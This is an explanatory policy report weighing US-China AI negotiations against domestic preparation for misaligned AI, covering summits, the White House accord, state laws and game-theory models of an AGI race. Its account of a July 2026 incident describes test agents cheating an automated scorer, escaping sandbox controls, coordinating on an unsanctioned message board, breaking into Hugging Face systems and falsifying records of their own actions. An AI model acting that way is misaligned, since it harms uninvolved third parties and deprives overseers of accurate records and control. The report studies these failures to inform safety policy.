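# Negotiating with China and preparing for misaligned AI: how the United States can weigh the two

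## What are the two tasks, and where do they pull against each other?

The United States and China are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which leaves American policymakers with two tasks. One is to negotiate with China over how both countries develop and use the technology. The other is to prepare at home for AI systems that may pursue goals nobody intended. A government can work on both at once, but they draw on the same time, technological lead and political will, and a step that helps with one can set back the other.

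Officials and researchers do not all use basic terms the same way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can mean AI that does most of the thinking work people do, or all of it. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Under a definition that required only "most", a government would consider AGI achieved earlier, and any treaty duty or emergency power tied to AGI would take effect sooner.

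Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly all thinking tasks, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. The president told reporters he prefers the term because "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A White House fact sheet announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), so the dialogue is about AI of every kind, including AI already on sale.

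An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control is a further step, in which people can no longer reliably correct, contain or shut down the system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because a misaligned system may still be under control if its safeguards hold.

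Researchers disagree about how bad things must get before the term "loss of control" applies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases where people hand control over passively. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes three degrees. A "deviation" causes small harm that people can stop easily. A "bounded" loss of control causes severe harm that people can still stop, and a "strict" one causes severe harm that they mostly cannot.

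### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that act on a computer by themselves, in isolated virtual machines. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

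OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

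Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many of them had tasks with no solution and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. METR concluded that the attack, which did not improve their scores, was mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the right answer by illicit means and kept going because they wrongly thought the scorer was checking how they had got it.

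The break-in is good evidence that misaligned behaviour by today's systems can damage an outsider with no part in the test, and that the people in charge can be slow to notice. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access as early as late May. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the same behaviour, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up OpenAI's technical report as a record of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

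The incident is much weaker evidence about how a future system would behave. OpenAI regained control by stopping the runs and quarantining the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the prototype mainly responsible, so on Apollo Research's scale the case is a deviation, or at most a bounded loss of control. The prototype was never meant for release, and it ran without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI calculates that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims are the company's own, and the second may slightly overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation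 to make them better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

Less reassuringly, the agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's analysis is also limited, because there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask after any such incident whether the agent would have gone further under different circumstances, but nobody can answer that from this case alone.

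The wider research does not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the danger "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious flaws, chiefly that it comes from artificial settings. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it predates the break-in, in which at least the damage was real. They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous traits realistically, because a responsible laboratory would not run the experiment. Sanger and Volz note in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that many computer scientists consider the warnings overinflated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting problem for governments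 an "evidence dilemma": acting early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

### What each task consists of

Diplomacy over AI can be more or less ambitious. In its most modest form, one government warns the other that something has gone wrong before the other mistakes it for an attack. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. More ambitiously, the two countries could agree on how to run certain tests, such as checking whether an agent will break out of its sandbox, and then compare results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests what such tests might track, including whether a system can copy itself or resist shutdown.

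Governments can also agree on rules for using AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November, at least in words, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The most ambitious agreements would limit AI development, for instance by capping the compute (specialised chips and data centres) used for a single model, or by halting certain research once it crosses a danger threshold. These agreements need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping its word. More ambitious agreements tend to require each country to reveal more. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, before anyone has decided whether a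 limit is wise.

Preparation starts with testing models, both before release and while a company uses them only in-house, as OpenAI was doing in July. It also requires security to prevent powerful models from being stolen or escaping. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to better protect model weights and the techniques behind them. Alignment research aims to make systems pursue the goals people intend. After the break-in, OpenAI expanded its training on one narrow part of this, rewarding models that stop or ask for clarification when a task turns out to be impossible.

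A country also has to assume that some of this will fail. Infrastructure resilience is the ability of services such as power grids, hospitals and banks to keep running or recover quickly when an AI system, or a person using one, attacks them. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national strategy. If so, they are less of a distraction from the race than they may seem.

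Response plans specify in advance who may shut a system down, how fast, and whom they must tell. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered one of its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours.

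### Four ways the tasks conflict

The two tasks compete first for time. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company spoke of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". One firm's pause does not shrink the American lead over China by much, since its American competitors carry on, but a pause by all of them would.

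In September, Trump put the US lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reports. He gave no basis for the figure, but if it is right, a six-month halt that China did not match would use up a third to half of that lead. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, makes the same objection in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, saying that adversaries will not stop if Washington slows down.

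The time that safety work takes is a drawback in itself, but it also puts the two tasks in conflict because a lead has two uses. Fist and colleagues want to extend the lead both to allow time for managing risk and to gain leverage in negotiations. Once the United States has used a month of its lead for safety work, its negotiators can no longer bargain with that month.

The United States' posture on AI sends signals to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States rehearse when and how it could intervene to keep China from building AGI, and that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets there first. These precautions are sensible if the main danger is a Chinese victory, but awkward if it is an AI system that neither country controls. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put a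 simulated National Security Council committee through such an emergency, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A real president in that position might well want Beijing's help, but Beijing would have good reason to think Washington was planning to sabotage its laboratories.

International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that both arm. This can happen even if neither government wants domination. Suppose Washington rehearses an operation against Chinese data centres purely as a precaution. Beijing cannot tell whether the US plans to attack, so it speeds up its own AI programme and hides more of it. American analysts then take the hurry and secrecy as proof that the precaution was needed.

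Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang extended this logic in 2025. According to the summary in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the president, they argue that if one state openly tries to become the only owner of superintelligence, its rivals will try to sabotage the effort and may attack its data centres. AI also adds a risk to the dilemma that tanks, for example, do not. A country that rushes has less time to test, so it becomes less safe from its own systems as well as from its rival's.

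The need for secrecy puts the two tasks in conflict even in modest diplomacy. Trump said of sharing AI with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Good security means telling outsiders as little as possible about what a model can do and where its defences are weak, but a useful warning consists of those facts. The incident channel already faces this problem. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September agreement, points out that the two governments have not specified which incidents justify using the channel or what each must tell the other.

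The July break-in gives some idea of how hard the disclosure would be. OpenAI invited METR to investigate and gave it over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but for intellectual property reasons allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning into the published report. OpenAI was dealing with investigators from its own country whom it had chosen to trust, and a government would presumably withhold much more from a rival.

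Leverage is the hardest of the four to assess. Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, help preparation to the extent that they protect the lead. They may also push China towards a deal or away from one. In November 2026 Washington tightened its restrictions days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi then gave Trump a rare airport welcome, and that the Chinese summary of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI.

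That could be read as a sign that pressure was working, since Beijing courted the man who could lift the controls. But the promise required little of China, the meeting produced no major breakthrough, and China's suspension of its ban on selling certain critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later that month. Bessent said after the summit that the United States would keep restricting chip sales, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). One episode isn't enough to tell which of the two readings is right.

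### How a calmer race would help

The two tasks can also help each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that competitive pressure can force companies to choose between releasing products faster and investing in reducing risk. An agreement that slowed the race would ease that choice, and because both countries would slow down together, the United States would not have to give up any of its lead to make time for safety work. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) says the arrival of AGI could raise the risk of conflict between the two countries but could also give them incentives to cooperate on reducing risk.

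The break-in suggests how companies might use the extra time. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to the tests in question. Extending it required only engineers and computing power, which a company in a close race has strong reason to use elsewhere. How much a deal would relieve that pressure depends on what each country expects to gain by coming first, which game theorists have tried to model. It also depends on whether the companies would use the extra time to work on safety or to get ahead of one another.

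## What has Washington done so far on each?

By early December 2026, the United States had agreed with China to discuss AI risks and to set up the incident channel. At home, the White House had obtained voluntary promises from AI companies and created a task force to recommend what the government should do next. No agreement limits how far or how fast either country may develop AI. The rules that require American developers to plan for a loss of control or report one come from the states.

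### Before 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. They issued no joint statement. By the two governments' accounts, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting. The commitment covers only the decision to launch, so a military could honour it and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, both of which shape what the person deciding believes. Neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance. The commitment appears to be the only restraint on the use of AI that both governments have put in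 writing.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing in mid-May, was mostly about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes a new "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Business Standard's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran deal* lists the other American announcements, which covered boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and Chinese promises on critical minerals, but not AI. Fudan University (2026), a sympathetic source in Shanghai, makes only the modest claim that the meeting helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

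In July, Reuters revealed plans for a formal AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign that Washington feared losing the race.

Officials then worked on the AI terms during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (Zhang 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handles the tariff talks, concentrated on the incident channel. At those talks, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Because Bessent is in charge of both subjects, AI competes with tariffs and farm exports for his attention, but he also has more to bargain with.

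Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own list of results, and the two passages on AI are close to identical. In both, the countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording differs in a few places:

- The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in the text that The Korea Times quotes. In the Chinese list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
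- The American channel is for "SI incidents" and the Chinese one for "AI incidents".
- The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese "in November 2026".

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list has no such item, and Beijing would presumably have used the term there if it had adopted it. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term.

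The difference does no harm now, but it could if the two governments later attach duties to the word. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with a present-day agent could cite the narrower, more usual meaning of "superintelligence" and argue that the accident was not an "SI incident".

Neither list limits development, sets a testing standard, provides a means of verification or defines an incident. The Chinese list does include one related commitment, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

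The administration quickly stated a limit on dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Bessent's plan for the dialogue

On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest official account of what the dialogue should do. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement.

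Of the items on this agenda, testing would help most with preparation at home, since a better test for dangerous behaviour is useful whoever invents it. But exchanging methods would not oblige either country to run the tests, share the results or hold back a model that fails. Bessent described the exchange as concerning models on their way to release, so the two governments would have to widen the agenda to cover in-house prototypes like the one behind the July break-in.

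### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Most of what is known about what they agreed on AI comes from what Trump and Bessent told journalists afterwards.

Reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" go back to an NBC interview with Trump that day, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a page from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. Trump reportedly added that "we didn't get into the definition". The next day, at the White House, he put it differently: "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The announcement is well supported, since it appears in an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but the evidence for the word "minimum"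 is weaker. NPR also found that nobody had said what the guardrails would look like, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The Chinese account is less specific about any agreement, but it addresses loss of control directly, whereas the September lists mention only "risks". Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. This proposal commits China to nothing in particular. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he does not seem to mean an international regulator when he talks about guardrails.

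Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the agreement, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip, concerns the military. He described its scope inconsistently. AsiaOne first quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but the others might allow it if a person had approved the campaign.

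VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Trump, Xi and Putin did issue a written declaration in Shenzhen the same day, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The military agreement may lack a text only because it came up late or officials are still drafting one. Until a text appears, the agreement is weaker than the one from Lima, although it covers far more.

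Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He said China's military wants AI partly to act faster than its opponents. A person with a few seconds to approve a recommendation counts as "involved" under any of Bessent's wordings. The agreement would also do nothing about a civilian system that escapes its developer, because nobody would have ordered it to act.

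### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. The summit will be held at Trump National Doral, a resort owned by the president's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), from the Russian newspaper AiF, reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend.

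Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Trump and Xi to sign at their meeting. Trade seems likely to come first. Reuters expects the meeting to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The wider G20 summit is unlikely to produce AI rules. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. It had already cut back the group's agenda by the summer, when *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) described Miami as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Any progress on guardrails would therefore have to come from talks between Trump and Xi.

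### The White House accord

Washington has also acted to prepare at home. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it morally binding. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it would in effect let the industry police itself.

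iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report, lists four promises the companies made. They will introduce robust internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, create teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. The committee will also judge whether the companies are keeping the accord. In early December, company representatives met officials to discuss the next steps. The companies committed to having the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and the White House said the companies wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

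These promises address one failure behind the July break-in, OpenAI's slow response to early warnings. A team whose only job is to watch for such warnings, with an auditor checking what it did about them, might have acted sooner. However, none of the four promises requires companies to stop a test or delay a release when the controls detect a problem, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes pursue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, but that is an indirect way to police what happens inside a laboratory.

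### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders Trump named are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent will also take part, although Trump's post does not name them.

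The group has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The group will also review how federal agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It will suggest how the government could respond better, including by using powers it already has.

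That review also matters for diplomacy, because Washington can warn Beijing only about accidents it knows of. If Carter is right that Bessent belongs to the group, then Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel, will also help decide how the government learns about the accidents it would report through it.

Trump tasked the group first with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and then with protecting Americans' interests. Clayton argues that these aims go together, because "being first will better enable us to address those risks". Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) presents preventing excessive regulation as part of the group's job. Trump's announcement does not give the group power to inspect a company or shut down a system.

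Two related measures have legal force inside the government, but neither deals with misaligned AI. In Executive Order 14434, also of 29 September, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most of their documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can deter people from using AI as a weapon, but if a system attacks somebody without instructions, they can do little beyond pursuing the company that ran it.

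### Federal testing

The federal government's main body for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department created it in June 2025 by renaming the Biden-era AI Safety Institute and changing its focus. CAISI was to work through voluntary agreements with developers, and its founding statement gave it no power to demand access to a model or block a release.

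In the same statement, the department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These risks come mainly from people misusing AI, although a test of hacking ability also shows what damage an uncontrolled system could do. The department also asked CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, including for back doors and covert malicious behaviour. CAISI is therefore the natural office to supply testing practices for Bessent's exchange, and also one that Beijing may regard with some suspicion.

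### State laws

California has gone further than Washington. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's strictest requirements apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

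The act explicitly covers loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The July break-in shows how much the definitions matter. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Deception also counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The agents' attempts to falsify records might qualify, but only if they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and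 a lawyer could argue either way about whether the attempts qualify. That ambiguity is a weakness in a rule meant to give the authorities early warning.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state caps the size or ability of a model. Both mainly require companies to explain their precautions and disclose failures, so a company that does this candidly and on time can keep racing.

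The federal government may also challenge these laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of an AI task force to fight state AI laws in court, and the attorney general announced it in January 2026. According to Bracewell, the Justice Department's new task force will take over that group's work. If the new task force defeated California's act before Congress passed a replacement, the country would lose its main binding rules on loss of control.

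### The next Congress

Congress could supply such a replacement, but not soon. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what any legislation would look like. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would reduce their committees' jurisdiction. The reporting duty in the FRONTIER Act would bring national rules closer to New York's.

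A few members of Congress want much more. In November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Such a pause would be the first American limit on AI development, and it would bind only American companies unless China agreed to match it.

In the table, a measure counts as binding if someone has a legal duty to obey it.

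| Measure | Date | Binding? | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplomacy** | | | |
| Biden–Xi statement | 16 November 2024 | No | AI control of nuclear launch decisions |
| US–China dialogue on AI | September 2026 | No | "Risks and benefits", otherwise undefined |
| Incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | No | AI incidents, undefined; could include loss of control |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Reported 20 November 2026 | No; no published text | Autonomous military action |
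| "Joint guardrails" | Announced 20 November 2026 | No; no published text | Undefined |
| **Preparation** | | | |
| CAISI testing | June 2025 | No; companies volunteer | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical misuse |
| California's SB 53 | In force 1 January 2026 | Yes, on large developers | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No | Dangerous capabilities in general |
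| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Not on companies | Federal policy and incident reporting |
| Justice Department task force | 13 October 2026 | Within the department only | Misuse by states and criminals |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force 1 January 2027 | Yes, on large developers | Severe harm, including loss of control |

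## When does it pay to race, and when to hold back?

The United States and China each set their own pace in AI while guessing at the other's. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these, where the best move depends on what somebody else does. Given estimates of how dangerous AGI would be and how much the winner would gain, game theorists can work out what follows, sometimes with surprising results, but they cannot supply the estimates.

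### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single decision by each of two countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them then develops AGI first, and if they chose the same pace, each is equally likely to do so.

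The result depends on four quantities:

- A is the payoff for being first.
- B is the payoff for being second, which comes from adopting AGI after the other country has built it.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still beats a hasty one. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them hurries. It covers misuse of AGI, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

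If China and the United States both hold back, the United States has a 50% chance of being first. If the United States hurries while China holds back, its chance rises to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first rather than second is worth A − B, the first-mover advantage. By hurrying, the United States therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, so it is better off hurrying only if the gain is larger than c.

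Now suppose China hurries. Both countries will bear c whatever the United States does, so c no longer affects the American choice. By hurrying too, the United States raises its chance from x back to 50%, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). It is therefore always better off hurrying if China does, however large c is.

When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, hurrying is what game theorists call a dominant choice: each country does better to hurry whatever the other does. Both countries therefore hurry, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray.

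When c is the larger of the two, mutual restraint becomes stable, meaning that neither country gains by breaking it alone. A race is also stable, because the best response to a rival that races is still to race. This is a coordination game in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but have difficulty reaching it together.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain from hurrying is then (0.5 − 0.3) × (100 − 20), or 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

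| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Hurries | Holds back | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 46 |
| Holds back | Hurries | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 14 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

With c at 10, a country does better to hurry whether its rival holds back (66 versus 60) or hurries (50 versus 34). Both countries therefore hurry and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. With c at 30, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (60 versus 46), but to hurry if its rival hurries (30 versus 14).

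The gain from hurrying also depends on B, the value of second place. If B rises from 20 to 80, that gain falls from 16 to 4, and restraint is stable even with c at 10. So a government that wants a calmer race can try to make second place better for its rival, for instance by promising to share AGI's medical and economic benefits, though this works only if the rival believes the promise. Abraham and colleagues also mention that the follower might benefit so much from the leader's work that B exceeds A, in which case hurrying would gain nothing.

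### When only one country is afraid

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. In practice, a leader's estimates of B and c depend partly on how he sees the other country, so the two leaders may well disagree.

If B stays at 20 but Washington puts c at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10, China does better by its own estimate to hurry, whatever the United States does. Hurrying is then worth 30 to the United States and holding back is worth 14, so it hurries too. It ends up in a race even though it considers the race very dangerous and worth only half as much as mutual restraint.

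Persuading Beijing of the danger is therefore useful even without a treaty. Once China's estimate of c passes 16, restraint becomes stable. But barely passing 16 would not help much in practice, because neither country can be certain what the other will do. Holding back is better by c − 16 if the rival also holds back, and worse by 16 if the rival hurries. So a country should hold back only if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above 16/c. The more a country fears the danger, the less sure it needs to be of the other's restraint. With c at 20, Beijing would have to be 80% sure of American restraint. With c at 30 it would need to be about 53% sure, and with c at 160 only 10%.

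It's hard to tell how far Beijing is from that point. Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI suggests that his estimate of c is above zero, but such a statement requires no concession from China. China has a reason to distrust American warnings, because the leading country benefits if the other slows down. A test that Chinese engineers can run on Chinese models would probably persuade Beijing more than an American briefing. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could be useful for this reason alone.

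Fear can also speed up a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) describes an extra reason to be first for a country that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. This "saviour premium" equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two AGIs' chances of being safe. If the loss would be 200, and Beijing gives Chinese AGI an 80% chance of being safe and American AGI 70%, the premium is 20. Doubling the loss to 400 doubles the premium to 40. Jay Clayton's case for being first rests on much the same reasoning. Persuasion helps only if Beijing concludes that haste is dangerous in its own laboratories as well as in American ones.

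### As AGI comes closer

Governments can change pace from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game of many rounds that ends when AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. Each earns C per round if both hold back, while a country that hurries alone earns F. If each country sticks to the pace it has chosen, mutual restraint is stable when

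(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The bracket is the net gain from hurrying once AGI arrives, and the fraction in front of it is the odds that AGI arrives this round. The right-hand side is what a country gives up each round by hurrying alone. In the worked example with c at 10, the bracket is 16 − 10, or 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a round, the left-hand side is only 0.67, so a small interim reward for restraint is enough. At a 50% chance the reward must exceed 6, and at 80% it must exceed 24. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer because the expected gain from hurrying outweighs what a country can still gain by waiting.

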